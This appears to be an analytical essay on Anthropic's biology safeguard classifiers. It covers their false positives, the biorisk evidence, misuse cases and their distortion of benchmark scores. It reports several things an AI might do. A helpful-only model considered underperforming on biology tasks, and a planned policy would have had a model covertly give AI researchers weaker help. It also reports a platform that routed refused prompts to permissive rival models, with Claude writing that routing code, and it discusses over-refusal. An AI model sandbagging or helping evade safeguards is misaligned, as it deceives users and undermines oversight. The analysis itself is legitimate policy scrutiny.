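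Together, the August and November figures imply a large fall in biology blocks since the launch. If the 85% reduction applies to all biology blocks, 15% of them remained after August, and a further 40% reduction leaves 9%, a fall of 91% in five months. This calculation assumes that people kept asking the same kinds of question. Some biologists probably stopped asking Fable about their work after a few fallbacks, and if Anthropic compared live traffic at different times, their absence would make the later filters look more lenient than they are.

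Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security, though researchers who need more access can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. Anthropic has a reason to keep the restriction, since the model's abilities are still growing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports from the new system card that experts in viruses that infect bacteria took part in another 16-hour exercise, and 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again judged the model to be below its higher threshold for biological weapons. thezvi agreed with that decision but complained that the company had not made clear what result would cross the threshold.

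The choice of fallback model also limits the help biologists get from Fable 5.2. Blocked biology questions still go to Opus 5, which is now behind both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for most everyday work on its Fable 5.2 product page. The reason may be that Opus 5.5 could provide much of the biology help the filter is meant to withhold. In a test on the same page of designing new proteins that bind to a target, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, a model whose biology abilities Anthropic makes available only to vetted users.

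## Were the researchers' complaints justified?

Researchers who complained that Claude's filters blocked homework and everyday health questions were right, and Anthropic largely conceded this when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026. Complaints about blocked professional research are harder to judge, because biosecurity specialists outside the company disagree about how dangerous Claude's help would be, and nobody has shown how well the filters keep that help from people who would misuse it.

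### A burden on one profession

Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, write in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) that the filters make Anthropic's public models unreliable assistants for many researchers. Anyone whose field the classifier treats as risky needs a second model to finish the tasks Claude refuses.

Averages over all subjects understate this burden for researchers in fields such as biology. In tests of Fable 5 before its launch, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

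A concentration of blocks in biology does not by itself make a filter bad. Requests for help with biological weapons are biology requests, so a good filter would also make most of its mistakes there. The filter should be judged by how many of its biology blocks were needed. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, describes an outside test that can help assess this. The test has one set of questions that models should refuse for everyone, 149 questions on dual-use research that they should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 harmless questions, some close to dangerous topics, that they should always answer.

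By that standard, Anthropic is right to block dual-use virology for the public, but wrong to block harmless questions near it as a safety margin. The launch filter blocked such questions by design, so it failed the last part of the test. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, admitted the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Anthropic defended the broad filter on the grounds that it let everyone else use the model weeks earlier. But the company also wrote in August that AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine. By that account, the filter kept Anthropic's best model from the field where it could help most.

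### Anthropic's case for worrying about biology

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company's fullest early explanation, gives two reasons for singling out biology. The first is that a virus, unlike most weapons, can spread far beyond its first victims. The second is that the physical obstacles have been shrinking, because synthetic DNA has become cheaper and standard reagent kits and laboratory machines are easy to buy. Know-how is therefore a larger share of what still stands in an attacker's way. A chatbot can supply it and, unlike a website, answer follow-up questions when an experiment goes wrong.

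Anthropic backed this with controlled trials. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts then graded the plans. People using the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer errors that would have made the plan fail. In a similar experiment in 2023, other researchers had found no significant difference between groups with and without an AI model.

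A written plan is still far from a weapon. Anthropic's only laboratory trial at that point, in 2024, had eight participants and found no sign that Claude helped. The internet-only group also did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than sceptics think. The trial is weak evidence either way, because only a very large effect would show with eight people, and an assistant can't improve results much if everyone succeeds at basic tasks. Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger laboratory study.

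The company described all this as a low-probability, high-impact risk and mentioned in a footnote that its staff debate how large the risk is.

By August 2026 Anthropic was using much stronger language. It wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the actor could not find elsewhere. It cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes, which could pass off dangerous tasks as ordinary research such as vaccine work. Anthropic concluded that wrongly blocking a question leaves a user with a weaker answer, whereas wrongly answering one could contribute to a catastrophe.

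The "significant uplift" claim is less settled than it sounds. Anthropic had judged in the system card, with some doubt, that Fable 5 fell short of its formal threshold for expert help. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the August post would not learn how close that judgment was.

### Is the evidence too thin?

The sharpest criticism of that evidence is *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 guest post for Cremieux by an anonymous biologist. The biologist argues that all technology has harmful uses, so anyone who wants strong restrictions on one technology must show that its balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad. Anthropic had not shown this with data that outsiders could check. Its system card reports scores on tests of virology tasks, evading DNA-synthesis screening and designing RNA sequences, but the public cannot see the questions,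 the model's answers or the grading.

The biologist couldn't inspect those tests, so the post examines BioMysteryBench, a set of data-analysis problems that Anthropic did release. In one problem, models had to name the human organ that a dataset came from, but the genes were from mice. In another, the sample labeled contaminated in the answer key showed no trace of the supposed contaminating bacterium. The biologist asks why anyone should trust the secret tests if the public one was this careless.

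A sloppy data-analysis test is weak evidence that the biosecurity tests are sloppy too, since different people may have built them with more care, but it is a reason to want outside review of them. The biologist also admits to checking the problems quickly and possibly making mistakes, and relied on another company's AI for some of the checks.

The biologist's better argument is that progress in biology depends on slow experiments, which no amount of reasoning can replace, so a clever model would speed up a weapons programme less than Anthropic fears. But if experiments are the limit, they slow medicine too, and a blocked answer delays medical researchers less. The biologist also writes that frontier models could save millions of lives, which is hard to reconcile fully with this argument.

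Ho and Berg (2025) had published a more careful review for the research group Epoch AI a year earlier. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight AI companies' tests and found no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. About 40% of Anthropic's biological tests were question-and-answer benchmarks, and models had by then reached near-perfect scores on most of the public ones. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such a test is reassuring, but a high score is ambiguous because real laboratory work is much messier.

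Ho and Berg also had trouble interpreting Anthropic's planning trial. The company defined significant additional risk as five times the internet-only score, which it put at 25%. That makes the threshold 125%, and Anthropic didn't explain whether scores could exceed 100%. They accept that some secrecy protects dangerous information, but doubt that it explains every omission. None of the companies' tests fully addressed sceptics' two objections, that an attacker needs hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory.

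Even so, Ho and Berg concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in switching on its ASL-3 protections. The tests could neither confirm nor rule out the danger.

The anonymous biologist would lift restrictions until someone proves the danger, whereas Ho and Berg accept a precaution until someone rules the danger out. Which position is more sensible depends partly on how much disruption the precaution causes. Ho and Berg were considering the narrow filter on Claude Opus 4. Being unable to rule out a danger may be enough to justify a filter that few people notice, but it is a much weaker reason to block nearly all of biology, and their endorsement does not extend to Fable 5's launch filter.

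Other specialists are similarly divided, partly because they have different attackers in mind. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* identifies three technical barriers that make it very unlikely, for now, that a lone attacker could engineer a virus and start an epidemic. It leaves state programmes, which worried Anthropic more by 2026, for separate analysis. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that her concern was specialised models trained on pathogen data, not off-the-shelf ChatGPT or Claude. She said this four months before Fable 5. The Belfer Center at Harvard, by contrast, considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk, including help from language models with protocols and troubleshooting.

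### Can attackers simply go elsewhere?

Constantinides and Quick also complain that other models answer requests that Claude refuses. Quick asked for a report on how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in a patient's sample. Laboratories use this method to remove human DNA so they can find the DNA of whatever is infecting the patient. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered.

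Quick gave two of the open models' reports, from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at their highest effort setting, 85%, and gave the Opus 5 report 75%. The DeepSeek report cost five cents and the Opus 5 report $2.15. The ranking means little because the test had only one question, and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers. But the test does show that blocking the question on Opus 5.5 protected nothing in this case, since Opus 5, an older Anthropic model, answered it well.

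Two weeks before Constantinides and Quick published their comparison, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a platform that systematically switched models to get around Claude's refusals. The platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. When Claude was likely to refuse a biology prompt, the platform sent it to a more permissive competitor. Claude wrote much of the code for this routing because the developers had presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals.

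The same report contains the best evidence for the opposite view. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had weaker filters and were much weaker at biology. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help. If that is right, the filters on better models reduced the help the researcher got without stopping the work. However, Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and nobody outside the company can check the conversations.

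How much a filter achieves depends on how much better the blocked model is than the best alternative. The blocked model was no better for questions about saponin, but it may be much better for the hardest research tasks, as Anthropic implies when it claims that Fable 5 offers help unavailable elsewhere.

The gap may not last. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies, including the makers of Kimi and DeepSeek, of secretly training their models on Claude's answers. In Anthropic's experiments, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contained little biology, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over. A filter that blocks biology questions can't prevent this. The anonymous biologist guessed in June that, because of Chinese models, any restriction would bring a delay of less than a year. A delay can still be useful if others use the time,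 for example to improve the screening of DNA orders. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND argued for several layers of defence that reinforce one another. Guerra thought AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

### Five cases that nobody can sort

Anthropic's threat report of 10 September 2026 shows why some blocks can't be counted as right or wrong. Anthropic describes five research efforts that could have supported biological weapons, and says it banned the accounts involved. It withholds the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, and writes that it does "not assert that they intended harm".

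| Research | What the biology classifier did |
|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus: mutations that help it spread and evade immunity | blocked the requests for help with a grant application |
| Bird flu: adaptation to mammals | confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family: evading immunity | let Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Venom toxins: a catalogue, then software to optimise them | let nearly everything through |
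| Bacterial and other toxins: redesign by computer | let nearly everything through |

Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reported that the company had disrupted "several potential plots", which is stronger than Anthropic's own wording. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya work into a weapon, but was concerned because a military institute was going to carry it out.

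Experts disagreed about the cases. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who had reviewed the report before publication, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". The virologist Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research told the journal Science that many, perhaps all, of the experiments were essentially basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek news article. Researchers often put mutations already seen in nature into a suitable virus, or a harmless stand-in, to learn what the mutations do.

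In *Anthropic Park*, one of a series of essays on risky virology, Wain-Hobson sees no purpose in the chikungunya work today except to threaten or do harm. In a second essay, he points out that all five groups hid their identities, which conscientious scientists would not do. He also quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said that nobody could determine from the report whether or how the research was related to a state weapons programme. Koblentz would want to see the scientists' publications, funding and affiliations first.

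The secrecy is weaker evidence than Wain-Hobson suggests. Anthropic does not serve the countries in question, so a cancer researcher there would have to disguise their location just as a weapons scientist would. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The restriction on access less easily explains why the researcher in the fifth case told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in progress reports to a national research programme.

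Breaking the access rules was also enough to justify the bans, whatever the research was for. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic says the reason was evasion of its regional restrictions, so the bans don't show that the company had identified any weapons work.

The classifier's block on the chikungunya grant was correct under its written rules, because the work involved making a virus more dangerous. Anthropic doesn't know whether the block was also right given the scientists' purpose, and the scientists may not know either. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet programme Biopreparat thought their work was basic or defensive.

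Any false-positive rate based on the requester's purpose is therefore a range. Suppose a classifier blocks 100 research requests, of which 60 are clearly harmless, five are clearly harmful, and experts can't agree on the other 35. Between 60% and 95% of the blocks were mistakes, and a better classifier would not narrow the range, because the missing information isn't in the text of the requests. Anthropic similarly concludes that a classifier in such areas "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". The company now favours combining filters with vetted access.

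### A rule that users cannot read

Biologists at least know when Fable 5 has blocked them, because the app openly redirects them to a weaker model. Fortune (2026) compared this with Anthropic's limits on AI research. Fable 5 was to give AI researchers deliberately less effective help without telling them, in an estimated 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make those limits visible too, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

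Users can see that a request was blocked without understanding why. Constantinides describes a week in which Claude refused test questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. No user could work out a rule from those responses. Feedback may improve a later version of the classifier, but it does not get the sender an answer.

Publishing the exact boundary would tell attackers how to stay just inside it, which is a good reason to withhold some details but not to withhold everything. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers published the whole constitution of their chemical-weapons classifier in a paper. A similar document for biology, with the most sensitive entries removed, would let scientists check whether their field is on the wrong list.

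Some critics object less to the hidden rule than to a company writing it. One academic told Science that a company like Anthropic can decide for itself whether research is dangerous and "just shut it down". Wain-Hobson quotes this remark with disapproval, replying that scientists have a poor record of policing risky virology and would disagree for so long that any consensus would come too late. On the other side of the debate, the physician Céline Gounder, who was alarmed by the five cases, stresses in *Anthropic report* (2026) that the company acted voluntarily, with no legal guardrails behind it. Because a company can drop voluntary restrictions whenever it chooses, both sides have a reason to want public rules.

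### Lost answers against a possible catastrophe

Anthropic's asymmetry compares one lost answer with one catastrophe. The filter blocks many answers, though, and only slightly changes the chance of a catastrophe. The fair comparison is between totals, and blocking is worthwhile if

p × r × H > N × v

The left side is the expected harm prevented in a year, where p is the chance that someone would carry out a catastrophic attack with the unfiltered model's help, and H is the harm it would do. The filter removes a fraction r of that chance, after allowing for attackers who get past it or use papers and other models instead. On the right, N is the number of harmless requests blocked in a year, and v is the average loss from each, which is the value of the full answer minus the value of whatever the user gets instead.

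With invented numbers, if p is one in 100,000, r is 10% and H is a million deaths, the filter saves one life a year on average. If a life is valued at $10 million and the filter blocks 10 million requests a year, the benefit is $1 per blocked request. The filter is justified if the average lost answer is worth less than that, which seems plausible when another good model answers at once. If attackers can easily go elsewhere and r is 1%, the break-even value drops to ten cents. If p is one in 1,000 and r is 10%, it rises to $100. Two people whose estimates of p differ by a factor of 100 can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making an error.

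The harm from blocking research includes any lives lost to delayed treatments, as well as researchers' annoyance. A treatment that saves 1,000 people a year saves one about every nine hours, so a filter that delayed it by nine hours would cancel out the life the filter saved in the first example. Fallback makes large delays less likely.

The inequality should hold for each subject separately. For a school question on natural selection, p × r is almost zero, so blocking it was defensible only while Anthropic had no classifier that could tell schoolwork from research. For work on making viruses more transmissible, p × r may be many times higher than the average, and N is small because few people do this work.

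Nobody has measured most of these terms. Anthropic must know how many requests it blocks, but calculating N requires knowing which of them were harmless, and the September cases show that some can't be classified. There are very few estimates of v beyond small comparisons like Quick's. Planning trials and exam scores provide only indirect evidence about p, and H depends on the pathogen and on how quickly governments respond.

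r may be the most useful term to study next, because part of it can be measured. Specialists with controlled access could ask the best open-weight models questions that Fable 5 blocks, then grade how much of Fable 5's unfiltered answer those models already supply. Blocking a question protects very little if those models supply nearly all of the answer.

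## How do wrongly blocked questions distort tests of what a model can do?

Comparing Fable 5's unfiltered answers with those of open-weight models would require special access, because anyone who tests Claude through Anthropic's public programming interface (API) measures the model and its filters together. If a filter blocks a chemistry question, the tester learns nothing about whether Claude could have answered it. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the testing program Inspect, that a blocked task typically scores zero, which looks the same as a real failure.

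In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models, five times each, and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Use of Anthropic's API strongly predicted refusal, which the researchers attribute to the access route rather than to the models themselves. When they reworded the standing instructions for five models, the refusal rates of the two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. This only partly supports their explanation, because a model that had firmly learned to refuse would behave the same way as a separate filter. A recorded stop reason for each response would be more direct evidence.

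Blocks can also invalidate a model's results on an entire test. Weidener and colleagues cite ABLE, a benchmark in which AI agents use protein-design software. Three of six leading models refused every task, so a score of zero doesn't show whether those models can design proteins.

### One set of answers, three scores

Suppose a model without filters would answer 90% of 100 chemistry questions correctly, and a filter blocks 26 of them, about the share of GPQA's chemistry questions that the 2025 research classifiers blocked. If the model does as well on the remaining 74 as on the whole set, it answers 66.6 of them correctly on average. The score then depends on how the tester counts the 26 blocked questions.

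| Treatment of blocked questions | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | (1 − b) × a | 66.6% |
| Drop them | a | 90% |
| Accept a fallback model's answers | (1 − b) × a + b × f | 84.8% |

Here b is the share of questions blocked (26%), a is the model's accuracy on the questions it answered (90%), and f is the fallback model's accuracy on the blocked ones (70% in this example). A tester who wants to know the model's own ability needs a fourth quantity, m, the accuracy the model would have had on the blocked questions:

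true score = (1 − b) × a + b × m

Nobody can observe m through the public API, so each treatment assumes a value for it. Counting blocks as wrong sets m to zero, dropping the blocked questions sets it to a, and accepting the fallback's answers sets it to f. The last two can make the score too high or too low. If the blocked questions are harder than the rest and the model would get only 60% of them right, its true score is 82.2%. Dropping the blocked questions then overstates the score by 7.8 points, and accepting the fallback's answers overstates it by 2.6 points.

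A tester who knows nothing about the blocked questions can still give limits, because m must lie between 0 and 100%:

(1 − b) × a ≤ true score ≤ (1 − b) × a + b

For the chemistry test, the limits are 66.6% and 92.6%. The gap between them always equals the share of questions blocked, so running the other 74 questions again won't narrow it. If a rival model with no filter scores 80%, the test can't show which model is better at chemistry.

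The right score also depends on what the tester wants to know. A developer without a fallback gets 66.6% of the answers, and someone using an app that switches models gets 84.8%. Only people interested in the model's underlying ability, such as those assessing its dangers, need m.

### What outside testers reported for Fable

Vals AI has published the most useful figures because it gives two versions of some scores. It ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that this mainly affected four tests, including GPQA and the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.1. For the next model, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also gives the number of tasks on which a fallback model helped. The scores in the third column below are calculated from these counts or from the difference between the other two scores.

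| Test and model | Tasks diverted | Diverted tasks dropped | Fallback accepted | Diverted tasks counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 38–44% | 89–100% | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 23 of 267 | 86.5% | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 195 of 262 | 41.8% | 22.90% | 10.69% |

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports both of Vals AI's scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and adds that the model fell from second place to 94th when refusals counted as failures. The two scores also give a range for the share of questions the filter blocked. They differ by 37.62 percentage points, which must come from blocked questions that Opus 4.8 got right, so the filter blocked at least 37.62% of the questions. Fable 5 itself answered at least 55.56%, so the filter blocked at most 44.44%.

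When a fallback model answers the blocked questions, the GPQA score barely reflects the blocking. Anthropic measured 94.1% for the unfiltered Mythos 5 and considers the test saturated, meaning leading models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. If the fallback model is nearly as good as the blocked one, the blended score can look normal even when a filter has blocked two questions in five.

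SRE Bench shows the opposite problem. Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it completed alone, while runs in which a fallback model took over at some point passed 32 of 195. The diverted tasks may have been harder, the fallback models may have been weaker, or the switch may have disrupted the work. Fable 5.1's own pass rate could be anywhere from 10.7% to 85.1%, depending on how many of the diverted tasks it would have passed alone, so the result is nearly useless as a measure of the model. It is still useful to customers, who can expect a pass rate of about 23% with the fallback.

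Averages over many tests hide these effects. Counting diverted tasks as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the overall Vals Index by only about 0.2 points, and Fable 5.1's by about one point.

Artificial Analysis (2026) accepts the fallback's answers and publishes a single blended score, along with how often the fallback was used. Fable 5 used the fallback on 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index, 9% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and 9% of questions in AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and false answers. It used the fallback on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, which consists of office work.

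These counts let readers estimate the score that the company left out, which would count blocked questions as wrong. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam with the fallback, so the missing score must lie between 44% and 53%. Opus 4.8 scored about 46% on the whole exam. If it did equally well on the diverted questions, it contributed about four of the 53 points, and Fable 5 answered about 49% of the exam correctly by itself. Fable 5 would then have beaten Opus 4.8 by about three points instead of seven.

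For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of output tokens across its index. This can't be compared with the earlier 8% figure, which was a share of tasks. If a fallback model wrote only the last tenth of an answer, the whole task would count as diverted, but only a tenth of the answer's tokens would.

### Blocked questions are not a random sample

Dropping blocked questions is fair only if they are about as hard as the others, and good evidence suggests they often differ in kind. LatchBio, which makes biology benchmarks, ran Fable 5.1 on its full set in September 2026, for 10,552 attempts in total. The filters nearly always stopped tasks on how viruses escape immunity or adapt to new hosts. They also stopped work with less obvious risk, such as assessing how human gene variants affect the response to a drug. They never stopped tasks on laboratory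 animals such as zebrafish and mice, and let through genomic tasks that only required counting.

A score on the remaining tasks would therefore measure data processing more than the interpretation of human or viral biology. On TxBench-PP, one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 answered only seven of 100 tasks. Even if it got all seven right, its true score could be anywhere from 7% to 100%. For this reason, LatchBio called a numerical comparison with Opus 5 "quite difficult" and instead described individual tasks on which Fable 5.1 had reasoned better. That was sensible, though such examples can't show how often Fable 5.1 is better.

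One partial remedy is to compare models only on the tasks that the filtered model completed by itself. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, did this after Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the remaining tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. This comparison is fair for those tasks, even if they differ from the ones Fable 5 refused.

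The diverted tasks were about as hard as the others, at least for the rival model, GPT-5.5, which passed 24.0% of all tasks and 23.8% of those that weren't diverted. Dropping the diverted tasks therefore probably did little to distort the results here. However, the published figures are not fully consistent. Fable 5 and its fallback passed 17.6% of the diverted tasks and 22.0% of all tasks, which would mean that about 15% of tasks were diverted rather than 35%. The rates may cover different sets of tasks.

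Long tasks are also harder to classify as blocked or answered. Outside LatchBio's biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came after Fable 5.1 had started work. In the median case, it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. LatchBio suspects that the raw data triggered many of these blocks, since the model had opened a file in a format used for gene-expression data in 40% of the cases. A tester who checks only whether the filter blocked the opening prompt would wrongly record these tasks as allowed.

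### How Anthropic tests its own models

Anthropic can avoid the problem by testing versions that the public can't use. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic says it tested several "helpful-only" snapshots, saved at different points in training, alongside normal ones. Half a year later, in the card for Opus 4.5, it says that many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. Using the highest score is a cautious way to look for danger, but it makes those results a poor guide to the model customers get.

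Anthropic ran its biology tests on two versions of its 2026 model, Mythos 5. It used an early helpful-only version for the tests about known weapons, the red-teaming and the trials with human participants. It used the final version for the automated tests about novel weapons, because those tasks were not prone to refusals. The helpful-only version still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks. Anthropic thinks this did not affect its conclusions, but it did not directly compare the two versions' abilities. Even without the classifiers, then, a test may miss some of what the model can do.

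Ho and Berg's review for Epoch AI argues that a low score on a biology test is reassuring, which is true only if nothing blocked the model from answering. A filtered model can score near zero even if it is able to answer every question, and anyone who stole the model or got past the filter would have its full ability. SecureBio's BioTIER test avoids this problem because it is designed to measure refusals, so a blocked question counts as a result rather than missing data.

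For ordinary capability tests, Anthropic chooses between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 case by case and states which one it used. All the life-science scores and the GPQA score come from Mythos 5. A biologist using these scores to choose a model would see results that Fable 5 could not deliver at the time. Anthropic followed the same practice for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 in the September card.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is one of the few tests for which Anthropic reports scores for the unfiltered model, the filtered model and the fallback model. Mythos 5 (unfiltered) scored 88%, Fable 5 (filtered) scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 (the fallback) scored 82.7%. The filters diverted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, which reduced its lead over Opus 4.8 from the unfiltered model's 5.3 points to 1.6.

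That is more than would be expected from the number of diverted trials. If those trials had been typical, replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 on a fifth of the trials would have lowered the score by about 1.1 points (0.209 × 5.3). Some of the excess could be chance, since each model had only 445 trials. The filters may also have stopped the tasks on which Mythos 5 had the largest advantage, or the switch may have come too late for Opus 4.8 to recover.

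ProgramBench requires a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form. Anthropic gives no separate score for Fable 5 on this test because the cybersecurity filter blocks that kind of task. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a 100% fallback rate on the test, so a blended score would have measured only Opus 4.8, the fallback model.

### What a tester should record

The stop reason matters most, because without it a tester can't distinguish a block from a wrong answer or a refusal that Claude wrote. Inspect can be set to raise an error whenever a filter declines a request, so that a blocked question isn't silently scored as zero. Testers should also report how often their software retries after a refusal. One agent program that comes with Inspect retries three times by default and another doesn't retry at all, so the same model could get different scores from them.

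The tester also needs to know which model produced each response. Inspect logs both the requested model and the one that replied. But UK AISI notes that when a fallback succeeds, Anthropic's API doesn't report which category of filter stopped the original request. A tester who turns on fallback from the start therefore can't tell biology blocks from cybersecurity blocks.

For single questions, the tester can run the whole test without fallback, save the category of each block, and then send only the blocked questions to the fallback model. All three scores can be calculated from this one set of results. This method works less well for long tasks, where the fallback model would normally take over half-finished work.

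Testers should also count blocks by subject. The testers who gave 120 exam questions to Fable 5 did this, and they also recorded their version of Claude Code, but not the date.

The date of a test matters because Anthropic can change a filter without renaming the model. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new cybersecurity classifier, Mercor, another company that tests models, measured 54.8% on its software-engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE. The score was about 10 points lower than in June, which cut the model's lead over Opus 4.8 roughly in half.

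How a tester reaches the model can matter even more. On SpatialBench-Verified, a test of analysing gene activity in tissue, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in an agent program called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 had refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity, so neither program always gets fewer refusals. The choice of cloud service also matters, because Inspect's fallback setting works only with Anthropic's own API. For Claude models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, Inspect gives a warning and ignores the setting.

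Running a question several times shows whether the filter blocks it consistently. If the filter stops a question in two runs out of five, the other three still provide evidence of what the model can do. In the chemistry example, if 10 of the 26 blocked questions got through at least once, only 16 would have no answer to score. The answers that got through may be unusual, for instance shorter or vaguer than the blocked ones, so the tester should report them separately.

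Repetition doesn't correct the bias, though. For Terminal-Bench and a few other tests, Vals AI's *Methodology* describes calculating the standard error from the differences between runs, currently three:

standard error = standard deviation of the run scores ÷ √(number of runs)

If the filter blocks the same 26 chemistry questions every time, scores will vary little between runs. The tester could then report 66.6% with a small standard error for a model whose true score is 90%.

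A published result should therefore include the number of blocked questions and the scores under at least two ways of handling them. For the chemistry test, a complete entry would give the date, the software and the number of runs. It would also state that the filter blocked 26 of 100 questions, that the model scored 66.6% with blocks counted as wrong and 84.8% with a named fallback model, and that its unfiltered score could be anywhere from 66.6% to 92.6%.

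## How can a legitimate researcher get an exemption?

Life scientists whose work the filters block can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP), which opened in autumn 2026. Approved applicants get Claude models with looser biology filters. Earlier exemptions went mainly to organisations that Anthropic already knew or had selected itself, so other biologists had few exemptions they could apply for.

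### Known customers first

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required criteria for giving trusted users different access. In its May 2025 activation report, Anthropic described a verification system meant to avoid "blanket restrictions that might hinder legitimate use". The system was for organisations that had an established relationship with the company. Anthropic checked that they were legitimate, had basic security measures and had complied with its usage policy. Those that passed could receive "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions". Anthropic continued to monitor them and could switch the filters back on if it found possible misuse or work outside the exemption's scope.

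In its longer safeguards report from the same month, Anthropic described a broader exemption. Staff manually vetted users with a legitimate business need, and those who passed could use models whose output the real-time classifiers did not restrict. A targeted exemption might let a virologist ask about one group of viruses but still block questions about the rest, while with an unrestricted model, only Claude's own refusals would remain. Anthropic may have offered both, depending on the customer.

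These criteria favoured established customers. A new biotech company had no record of compliance. A university laboratory whose members each paid for their own subscription had no organisational relationship with Anthropic, even if all of them used Claude daily.

When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it told customers in biological research and cybersecurity that they could ask their account team about joining an allowlist of exempt customers. Account teams serve business customers, so a student or independent scientist with an ordinary subscription would not normally have one.

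### Twelve weeks without open enrolment

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the main exemption for biologists became access to Mythos 5, the same model with some filters removed. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, reported that Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to "selected biology researchers" and members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

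Even selected laboratories lost access within days, when Anthropic suspended both models after the US government's export-control directive. Past announcements listed on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page show that the company restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations" after the government approved. Selected laboratories in other countries may have had to wait longer.

By late August, Anthropic was building a more permanent route. It said in *Expanding our support for scientists* (27 August) that it was working with the US government on a programme to let life-science professionals use Mythos-class models, and that it had enrolled the first participants. Other biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus-class models for professional work. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it wrote that it expected to open enrolment for scientists "soon".

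That was 84 days after the launch of Fable 5. Biologists outside the selected group therefore had no open enrolment for Mythos 5 before its successor replaced it. Anthropic's models improve so quickly that a researcher who waits 12 weeks can miss a whole version.

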